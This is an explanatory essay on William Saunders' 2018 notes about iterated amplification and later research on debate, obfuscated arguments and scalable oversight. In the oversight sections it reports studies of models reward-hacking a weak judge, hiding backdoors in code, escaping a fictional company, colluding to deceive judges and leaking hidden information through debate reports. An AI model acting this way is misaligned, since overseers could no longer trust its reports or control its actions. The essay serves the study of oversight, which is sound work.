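# William Saunders' 2018 "Amplification Discussion Notes" and what became of its open questions

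## The 2018 discussion and the method it examined

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, while making sure the systems still try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it on his blog. Other writers often call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. On 1 June 2018, William Saunders posted *Amplification Discussion Notes* on LessWrong, a forum for much of the early debate about AI alignment. The notes are short excerpts from an online chat about the scheme between Saunders, Christiano, Wei Dai and Andreas Stuhlmüller. In them, Christiano answers questions about what the scheme has to achieve and what he is content to leave out, though two of the questions remain unsettled.

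### The training loop

The proposal responds to a trade-off that Ajeya Cotra (2018) described in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's idea. A developer who wants an AI personal assistant could reward it whenever its user seems satisfied with how things turn out, and let it find its own methods. The assistant may become far better than any human one, but the reward only approximates what the user cares about, and Cotra warns that the best way to score well on an approximation could be disastrous. The developer could instead train the assistant to copy a human expert. This is much safer, though not perfectly safe, but it limits the assistant to roughly human ability. Iterated amplification starts with this safer approach and tries to increase the assistant's ability from there.

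Cotra's model for the climb is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves. A search procedure consults the network many times, looking ahead through possible continuations, and settles on better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then trains to predict the search's choices directly, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Christiano keeps the cycle and replaces the search procedure with a person who delegates. With H for that person and A[n] for the model after n rounds, one round is:

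A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the first step, amplification, H splits a task into parts, hands them to copies of A[n] and assembles their answers. In Cotra's example, H is doing the personal assistant's job and has one copy find a time for the client's team meetings, another choose the client's lunch and a third balance the client's budget. H with helpers is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than H alone. Distillation then trains a single fast model, A[n+1], to reproduce what the whole group does, and copies of that model become H's helpers in the next round. The "overseer" is whoever splits the tasks and judges the answers, which is H at first and later H with the models' help.

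A simple calculation shows why the loop might be useful. Call the work H can do in one sitting a session, give H three helpers, and suppose that A[0], which has learned to imitate H, can do one session's work. In the first round, H and the helpers together do 1 + 3 = 4 sessions' work. If distillation loses nothing, A[1] can now do 4 sessions' work by itself. In the second round, H again contributes one session and each helper contributes 4, for a total of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. The third round gives 40, and the tenth gives 88,573. H never spends more than one session on a task, and nobody has to run the full tree of delegated work, because distillation has trained the model to do the work of the lower branches.

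The sum depends heavily on lossless distillation. If each new model kept only a third of its group's worth, the totals would rise by just one session a round, from 4 to 5 to 6. The sum also assumes that sessions are interchangeable, but thirteen people who each see a fragment of a problem for an hour may not equal one person who thinks about it for thirteen hours. Research on this question of task decomposition is called factored cognition. The starting value is also optimistic. Cotra assumed that A[0] would come close to human ability, and a reader replied that this was misleading and that Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

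The loop must produce a model that is both capable and still on the user's side. To keep it on the user's side, Cotra wrote, distillation must copy the group's behaviour without introducing goals the group lacks, and amplification must combine well-meaning helpers into a group that still means well. Her remaining condition is that at least some people are capable enough to eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could, given unlimited time and memory and equally able assistants. Cotra wrote that Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on amplification and on this last condition.

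There was little evidence about the method in 2018. *Supervising strong learners* (2018), the paper that set out the method that October, defines the same composite of a human expert and several copies of the current model. But when OpenAI announced the first experiments, it explained that it had used an algorithm in place of H because real people brought complications that the team had put off. The four met online shortly before Saunders posted the notes, and they argued mostly from thought experiments.

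### What Christiano claimed

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is wrong about H but still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine learning system, and "what H wants" is even harder to pin down. He still kept the definition, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he gave it the more specific name "intent alignment".

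The scheme also relies on corrigibility, which means being helpful to the user while keeping the user informed and in control. Saunders (2018) showed in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post he published six weeks before the notes, that a careless split of a task can destroy corrigibility. Suppose H has to work out what action the user wants, and asks one helper what the user's values are and another what action is best according to those values. The second helper is then optimising for a rough model of the user's values. If that model is wrong, the action will be wrong too, and the procedure has no step that brings the user back in.

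The April post also clarifies how limited Christiano's claim was. Saunders, who stressed that he was giving his own reading of Christiano's writing, said the method would produce an agent that does what its overseer would want and is about as capable as some known unaligned machine learning algorithm, with a reasonable increase in the resources needed for training. Christiano did not claim that the agent could directly solve every problem a human can, beat an unaligned competitor, or safely design its own successors. Nor did he claim that it would never misread a command or the user's values, or never take a catastrophic action. Showing that an aligned agent could still make a terrible error therefore does not refute the scheme, but it does raise doubts about how much safety the scheme would provide.

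### How much the overseer may see

In April, Saunders mainly wanted to distinguish two views of the overseer that he had found in Christiano's posts. He called them high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each task. They can read as much of the input as time allows, look at whatever the helpers send back, and take requests in ordinary language. They mainly need to want to be helpful. A low-bandwidth overseer may only process inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether those inputs are the original question or the helpers' answers. The overseer must pass anything bigger to other copies without reading it.

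The reason for so severe a limit is security. Among all the texts a person could read there may be some that would turn a well-meaning overseer against the system: a misleading philosophical argument, say, or a piece of blackmail. A system with a great many copies has a great many chances for one of them to meet such a text, and a corrupted copy can pass it on to the rest. If the set of permitted inputs is small enough, the designers can hope to verify that nothing in it works as an attack. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converted those numbers into things a person might look at:

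| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A size limit allows more words of ordinary English than of arbitrary phrases, because English is predictable and most ten-word strings never occur in it. Even so, a fairly long sentence exceeds the size Christiano thought safe, and a short paragraph exceeds the size he thought unsafe.

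With a set that small, it matters little that H is human, because the designers could write down H's response to every permitted input and replace H with the resulting lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. People would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the AI would learn those steps instead of learning to reason from humans in the usual sense. Much would have to be finished before training, including a sharper definition of corrigibility, ways to cut tasks into tiny pieces without losing either competence or corrigibility, and an explicit procedure for philosophical questions that a person who could see the whole situation might settle by judgement. Wei Dai had already objected that people use implicit knowledge in their work that they cannot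 break into pieces.

Saunders came away from the discussion more nervous about the scheme than he had been. He warned that readers would be overconfident if they credited the strengths of two different versions to a single proposal. The high-bandwidth version feels plausible and avoids some hard problems, but the low-bandwidth version was the one Christiano thought most likely to work. Saunders still saw a use for experiments on the easier, high-bandwidth version, because if people cannot solve problems by delegation when they can read freely, they will not manage it when they can read only ten words at a time.

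### The prize and the participants

The April post was a contest entry. In March, Christiano had offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with entries due by 20 April. He gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post and surrounding discussion on how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Saunders received $2,000 for the April post, which Christiano classed as a clarification rather than a new observation.

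The other $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, whose entry criticized the low-bandwidth safeguard. Langlois granted that a tight limit on inputs might protect each overseer. But a network of such overseers that can answer general questions can probably also run arbitrary programs, so a hostile input could make the network compute whatever an attacker wanted without corrupting any single overseer. Saunders added that overseers who see very little may also find it harder to notice an attack, so the limit may protect each overseer at the expense of the system's overall security.

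Christiano listed several possible dealbreakers when he announced the prize. Some parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human, yet impossible to split safely. Amplification might magnify certain errors. Overseers might be unable to tell what a model is doing, even if amplification works well. It might also be impossible to make the whole system harder to corrupt than its individual overseers. Langlois later pressed this last point.

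Stuhlmüller, who had not been among the prize winners, led Ought, a non-profit planning experiments on task decomposition with human participants. Christiano (2018) included Stuhlmüller's essay "Factored Cognition" in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts that began that October. Dai was one of the scheme's most persistent critics, and Saunders credited Dai's comments with helping to change his own view of it. Dai wrote more broadly about the safety of humans and AI systems in combination, and two essays on that subject won him $2,500 in a separate contest that Christiano also funded, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*.

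Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021 until he resigned in February 2024, according to his LessWrong profile as William_S. His work there included training language models to spot mistakes in other models' output. METR's *William Saunders* page lists him as a former member of its technical staff.

### What the notes contain

Saunders chose the excerpts from a longer transcript, which he linked with a warning that the participants had not written it to be easy to understand. The longest excerpt follows up his own question. He also noted that the conversation was mainly about amplifying humans, not about the later rounds of the loop. In the worked example above, amplifying humans is the step from 1 session to 4. Christiano's answers may hold for that step but fail in the tenth round, when the helpers are far more capable than H.

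The highlights in the notes fall under four headings. The first is about getting the system to propose the kinds of solutions a person would. Christiano suggests instructions such as taking a random human example or finding an analogy to a known one. He adds that the model should learn the whole range of what people would suggest, not just the ten suggestions someone collected. Under the second heading, Stuhlmüller asks how H would begin on a command whose words H does not understand.

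The third concerns limits. If machine learning cannot learn a task at all, Christiano does not expect amplification to perform it. If machine learning can learn the task only from a particular source of data, amplification will have to use that source too, and he concedes that some sources bring their own alignment problems. The system's safety may then depend on material that H did not produce, however carefully H reasons. The last heading, on problems that require creativity, divides the work between a generator that proposes solutions and an evaluator that judges them. This leads to what Christiano calls secure X-evaluation, which means testing a proposal for a property X in a way that a proposer looking for flaws in the test cannot fool.

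Saunders added two comments beneath the post, each labeled as an open question. In one, he asks how a system can stay corrigible when it reasons with concepts that H cannot understand. In the other, he asks how bad "honest mistakes" would be, meaning harmful results that the system neither sought nor knew about.

Some stored copies of the page run the post and its comments together without names, so readers can easily misattribute passages. The passage that begins "This is one of my main cruxes", which raises worries about compounding errors and unaligned successor systems, is another reader's reply to the second question, not the work of Saunders or anyone else in the chat. Dai took part in the chat, but the notes do not quote him. His doubts about honest mistakes appear only in a parenthetical remark by Christiano.

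The participants disagreed on three points. Christiano wanted an evaluator that knows about any harm the generator knows about, and Saunders pressed him on harmful side effects that the generator causes before it understands them. Stuhlmüller was not satisfied that H could vet reasoning that used concepts very different from H's own. Christiano considered honest mistakes much less worrying than alignment failures, and he understood Dai to either reject this view or be very unsure about it.

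## Whether the evaluator can know what the generator knows

Saunders asked whether safety would depend on the generator or the evaluator when a system has to produce something creative, such as a new machine design. The generator could make only the kinds of proposals a person would make, which are more likely to be harmless and easier to check. Or it could search every possible design by brute force, and the evaluator would then have to be good enough to reject the dangerous ones.

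In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Christiano replied that he saw no good way to avoid solving secure X-evaluation in either case. Human-like proposals are less likely to be malign, but human creativity can still produce malign ideas, and a human-like generator will not always be available. He thought that, at best, the process generating the proposals might not itself be malign, and he was unsure whether that would help.

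### Christiano's standard

Saunders then asked how an evaluator could tell whether a design had harmful side effects. Christiano answered that the evaluator should know about anything bad in the design that the generator knows about. By this standard, a harm the generator is unaware of does not make the design malign, so the evaluator can miss it too.

Saunders objected that a generator could exploit a harm before it understands it. Suppose that an evaluator scores factory designs by the purity of the product, and that venting solvent into the air outside raises purity. As the generator grows more capable, it may start to favour designs with vents because they score well, and only later work out why they score well and what the solvent does to the neighbours. Until then, the search selects for a harm that neither the generator nor the evaluator knows about.

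Christiano answered that a side effect unknown to both sides will rarely lead to higher scores. He agreed that it sometimes can, but was willing to accept such cases as "honest mistakes", since he had seen none that posed an existential risk. He also excluded any problem that could equally affect a well-meaning human with the AI's abilities, because any advice that helped the human would help an aligned AI too. Saunders' case remains, because the hidden harm in the factory is what raises the score, so a more powerful search will find more of it.

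Christiano also simplified the problem in two ways. He asked for security only "in the infinite limit", where neither side runs short of capability. He also treated keeping the evaluator ahead of the generator as a separate issue, though he granted that something would have to do this in practice. Later research has had difficulty with both points.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate is a training scheme in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Saunders built the web interface. The aim, close to the 2018 standard, was that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should tell its supervisors what they are.

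The team found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater who had made the statement, without that copy knowing how the debate had gone since. But the team had no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer that contain an error both debaters know is there but neither can find.

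The simplest example is RSA-2048, a number from cryptography that is the product of two very large primes. An honest debater can prove with a quick test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, who might see that factoring is much harder than the quick test, a clue that judges did not have in the arguments about physics.

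Suppose that a false answer rests on an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and that one step is wrong. A judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and must check 500 steps for an even chance. If the honest debater could always say which half of the remaining argument contained the error, ten halvings would be enough to find it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Debate was meant to provide this kind of guidance, but here the honest debater can't give it. A sound argument of the same length looks nearly identical to the judge, because all of its steps are correct, compared with 999 in 1,000 for the flawed one.

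This case fits neither of the situations Christiano described in 2018. The debater who built the argument knows its conclusion is false, so the argument is not an honest mistake, but the judge does not learn that the conclusion is false. The opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

The problem comes from limited computation. A debater with unlimited computing power could examine every step and point to the bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, if the debaters are all-powerful, a judge can check a computation with s logic gates by reading at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 gates. Real debaters are not all-powerful, and analyzing debate as if they were hid the problem. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly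 optimistic" and thought the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. It no longer requires the honest player to find the error. The full proof is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, whose July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The players are a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, and in the corrected version they proceed as follows:

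1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice's expected opening reward is larger the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier figure was off in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it was off in the other direction, she loses.
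4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, and so on down.
5. At the lowest level a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the verdict shows how far off Bob's last probability was.

After the opening reward, Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise with each round, so if Bob starts with a false estimate and later switches to the truth, an honest Alice gains more from the switch than she lost before it.

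Bob can now answer the 1,000-step argument well by giving the whole argument a probability near zero and each step a probability of 999 in 1,000. These figures are consistent because a single error is enough to make the argument fail. Alice does not know where the error is, so she cannot gain by challenging Bob's probability for any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy of this kind that needs only moderately more computation than Alice's. The proof requires splitting such an argument a few pieces at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. The proof constructs the strategy using the true answers, which is not practical, so training would have to find it some other way.

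The protocol works well for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. Suppose someone corrupts the answers to the subclaims, so that each has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, whatever the pattern of corruption. For example, suppose a claim that a drug works depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them found that it does. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always reversed, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps, one randomly placed error gives each step a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong and also reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000.

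Stability matters for usefulness because a dishonest Bob can use the same reply as an honest one. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct. Bob can call the argument false and give each step a probability of 999 in 1,000. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but only 0.001 off on any step, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and it rejects both. Safety does not depend on stability, because rejecting a false argument is the right result. But when an unstable argument is true, Alice needs a more stable one to establish the same conclusion.

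### Has the problem gone away?

Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 work with Christiano, commented on the 2025 announcement. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She wrote that an evaluator could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original problem was to tell the sound arguments from the others. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her first comment. Jacob Pfau also commented, saying he suspected that most people who knew about the problem should update significantly, because they had not realised that it threatens only usefulness.

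Barnes' point matters especially for iterated amplification. Christiano wanted agents roughly as capable as their unaligned rivals, and an overseer who rejects every long, delicate argument would give up some of that capability.

Another commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two players with the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would have. If Alice were much stronger, he expected her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against. Any protocol of this type, including Brown-Cohen and Irving's, would need some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". These protocols therefore assume that Bob, the evaluator's helper, meets the standard Christiano set for the evaluator.

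*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob either shows that the split is too unstable, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. He does not have to know which answers are wrong. If Alice's main answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of carrying the debate to another false answer, so over d rounds she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one held on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each player, whatever the other does.

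The savings can be large. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims and ρ is 4, an argument five levels deep has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, while 1/ρᵈ is one in 1,024. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the human's answers to questions. For the 1,000-step argument, asking the human m questions improves the chance of telling a flawed version from a sound one by at most m in 1,000. The crude calculation about random checks was therefore close to the real limit, which supports Barnes' view. Li and colleagues do not have a protocol that gets further, but they suggest that a future one might do so by using Bob's own ability to solve the problems that Alice solves.

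A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyses an older protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. By adjusting each report slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding a check for persistent discrepancies limits this but does not prevent it, and makes more work for the judge. Although the result is about a mathematical model, it shows a real limit of secure X-evaluation, because a perfect test for one property leaves the generator free to choose everything else about its proposal. Saunders' question about side effects was largely about that freedom.

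### Flaws that models notice but do not name

Christiano's standard can also fail when a model could reveal a problem but does not. Saunders studied this at OpenAI. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a model placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The same models learned both tasks, so the critic should have known about any mistake the summariser knew about.

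People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with critiques also found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own work, even though their work was harder to criticise.

The researchers then compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could state the flaw. They found no clear evidence that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. These models had learned from human examples, with no reward for hiding anything, so the gap probably reflects a lack of skill more than concealment. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that even a cooperative model has stated everything it knows, and a model trained to win approval has more reason to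 leave things out.

### The capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure the gap that Christiano had set aside. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it, and related the results to each model's general ability. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap when a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which may in turn oversee an even stronger one. This arrangement resembles the successive rounds of iterated amplification.

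| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide its role from the other players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden fault into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable models made better judges but were no better at misleading them. Even so, oversight failed almost half the time, and success rates fell further for stronger systems. The debate figure also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

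*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain when a weak judge benefits from a critic. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. On three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no effect. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. The researchers say five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a judge who doesn't test a critic's claims gains little from what the critic knows.

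Human judges also improved. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose from a low 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Barnes had argued in 2025 that such experiments should test whether debate finds the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline. By that standard, the human judges fall far short of knowing what the debaters know, since they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

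Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained its debaters to win, using mathematics problems and a weaker judge that stayed fixed. A model that trained alone against this judge soon learned to exploit it, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that tried to refute each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model that trained on the correct answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy lost by relying on the weak judge.

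This is the best evidence so far that a weaker evaluator can withstand a generator that is actively looking for its flaws, but the result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether it was right or wrong, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw.

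## Whether small steps can handle concepts the human lacks

Iterated amplification depends on H being able to split a task. When OpenAI announced the first experiments in 2018, it assumed that a person given a piece of a task can name its smaller parts. Someone defending a computer network, for example, can consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how an attacker might combine the two. Stuhlmüller asked how H would begin without understanding the task.

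In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Stuhlmüller's test was the command "Gyre a farbled bleg." H, the human, does not know the words but has access to data from which it is possible, in principle, to learn them. Stuhlmüller wanted to see the first few levels of questions and answers for this command.

Christiano began with the question of what the command means. That question splits into what each word means, which idioms the sentence contains and how its grammar works. Each answer is a large tree of facts rather than a short definition. The tree for "gyre" would cover what kinds of things usually gyre, what they gyre, when people would say gyring has happened, and why someone might ask for it. Most of this would be irrelevant to the command. The helpers would fill in the tree by looking up definitions, or by proposing their own and checking them against the uses they find. If one helper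 guesses that "gyre" means "polish", another can look for sentences in which people gyre things that nobody could polish.

This is a reasonable way to learn a word, but it is an easy case because H already understands everything in the tree. "Gyre" may be a new name for a familiar action, or a new combination of familiar ideas.

### Testing a concept by its consequences

Saunders' first open question was how a system could stay corrigible if it had to build complex concepts by interacting with its environment, and those concepts affected its reasoning in subtle ways. Christiano had no general answer, but expected to recommend searching through many possible concepts for one with the desired properties.

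His example was an "elegant" proof. A mathematician wants a score that ranks promising lines of inquiry above dead ends. The system tries many candidate concepts and measures how well each one separates the good lines from the bad. It also works out what else it would infer from a proof being elegant, besides that the proof will probably work, and H checks that those inferences are acceptable. If a candidate predicts success very well but the system also takes a high score as a reason to skip checking the proof, the candidate should fail H's check.

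Stuhlmüller pointed out that this example assumes H already has the concepts of a proof and a line of inquiry. If the system had to learn those concepts, or more sophisticated versions of them, H would be approving inferences that use concepts H lacks. He added that discussing examples would not help much, since people can only discuss examples whose concepts they know fairly well.

A person can check that a result is correct without understanding the concepts behind it. For example, someone who understands none of the ideas in a proof can use a proof checker, such as the program Lean, to confirm that every step is valid.

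A few months before the chat, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to find a concrete case of the problem. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop running at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. He chose this technique because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it.

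Yudkowsky accepted that the agents could do it by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program. But then their good intentions would not help, because none of them could tell whether the program was using the technique for good or evil. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for answering messages in a language he cannot read. The man may order a meal in perfect Chinese this way, but he cannot choose a dish he likes.

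Christiano replied that a system becomes unaligned only if something in it optimises for the wrong thing, not merely because no part understands the whole. He therefore hoped to start with weak agents that do not optimise for the wrong thing and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He agreed that the scheme fails if such optimisation is the only way to gain capability. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

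### Skills that people cannot explain

H may also lack access to concepts that H uses every day. The standard example, which Christiano credits to Dai, is translation. A bilingual person has learned to translate between French and English by seeing many phrases alongside their equivalents. They can translate a sentence by reading it, but they cannot write down the knowledge they use to do so. If the scheme cuts the sentence into pieces so that nobody reads all of it, it loses that knowledge.

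In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to split tasks anyway. Translations would get worse with each round, and the system might lose all knowledge of French and advise its user to consult a dictionary. He called what remains an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion or so most common queries. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still work out how to do almost anything, given the right information.

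Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that the same thing could happen to helpfulness. Dai tried to describe how he would be corrigible. He would build a model of the user, use it to interpret the request, then find an action that balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. Each step relies on knowledge of people and on judgement that he could not spell out. Someone with a shallow grasp of language also often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. Dai expected an overseer trained on small pieces to take requests too literally and not realise that it had misunderstood them.

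Dai and Christiano turned out to be using "corrigibility" differently. Dai had included the ability to model a user about as well as a person can. Christiano meant helping as well as the system's abilities allow, so a clumsy assistant could still be corrigible. He wanted a small core of reasoning that never works against the user's control and gets better at modelling users as amplification proceeds. He was not optimistic about finding a core that already modelled users well. Dai added a correction to his post, and Christiano called the argument a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

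The clarification removes part of Dai's objection, because a system can be bad at French, or at reading people, without turning against its user. But H still has to recognise which ways of pursuing a goal would weaken the user's control, and that too may depend on judgement H cannot put into words. Christiano wrote that he did not know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible.

### Getting the knowledge from elsewhere

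Christiano proposes recovering lost knowledge from sources outside the overseer. For example, a system that has lost its knowledge of French can learn from dictionaries, translated texts or human translators, then store what it learns in a form as rich as any that ordinary training would have produced.

Dai doubted that this would help, because if the overseers contribute little except following literal instructions, a developer might as well apply machine learning directly to the outside sources. Learning from people outside the system also brings back the original dilemma, because long exchanges risk corrupting them and short ones miss much of what they know. Dai later suggested that overseers who see only tiny inputs would be acting as "human transistors", running an algorithm that someone could program into a computer. Christiano answered that such an algorithm might work but be hopelessly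 slow, and that amplification could make it fast enough to compete. He thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance of a messy one learned from humans.

Christiano conceded in the chat that amplification is also exposed to the risks of any outside data it needs. Under *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter had argued that people were getting the wrong impression of the scheme, because it might be safe with small pieces or match the best systems with large ones, but could not do both at once. Christiano answered that any useful but possibly harmful source of data, whether people or a message from hostile aliens, poses a problem with or without AI. He thought each source needs its own solution, and he did not consider finding one part of his task.

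The same thread also covered creative insight, in which people use search habits they cannot describe. Saunders suggested that a system could acquire such habits on small problems. For example, the task might be to find a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. A model trained on many searches through the 1,024 strings of length 10 may learn which strings are worth trying. When the search moves to the 2,048 strings of length 11, H can ask a helper how likely a solution is to start with 0 or with 1, and search the more promising half first.

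The commenter objected that a helper might learn a shortcut it cannot describe, such as a link between the first digit and some feature of the problem. H would not know to use that shortcut on longer strings, so the search would still double in size with each extra digit. Saunders thought that asking for probabilities could pass on some of this knowledge, and that the system only needed to pass on enough shortcuts to keep extending the search. He admitted that imperfectly learned shortcuts might cause alignment problems of their own.

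### Early experiments

An experiment can test Stuhlmüller's objection only if nobody has worked out the steps beforehand. The first experiments didn't meet this condition. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another task, the model had to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times and say where one item ended up. The program that stood in for H repeatedly halved the number of shuffles, so a question about eight shuffles became two questions about four.

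The method worked about as well as training on correct answers, with at most a modest slowdown. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program on each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This suggests that learning to split a task can take far fewer examples than learning to do it. But the researchers had written the splits themselves, and they acknowledged that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

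Ought ran an experiment with human participants for *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It prepared short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, then showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Participants did not have to find the steps on their own, and film reviews contain few unfamiliar concepts.

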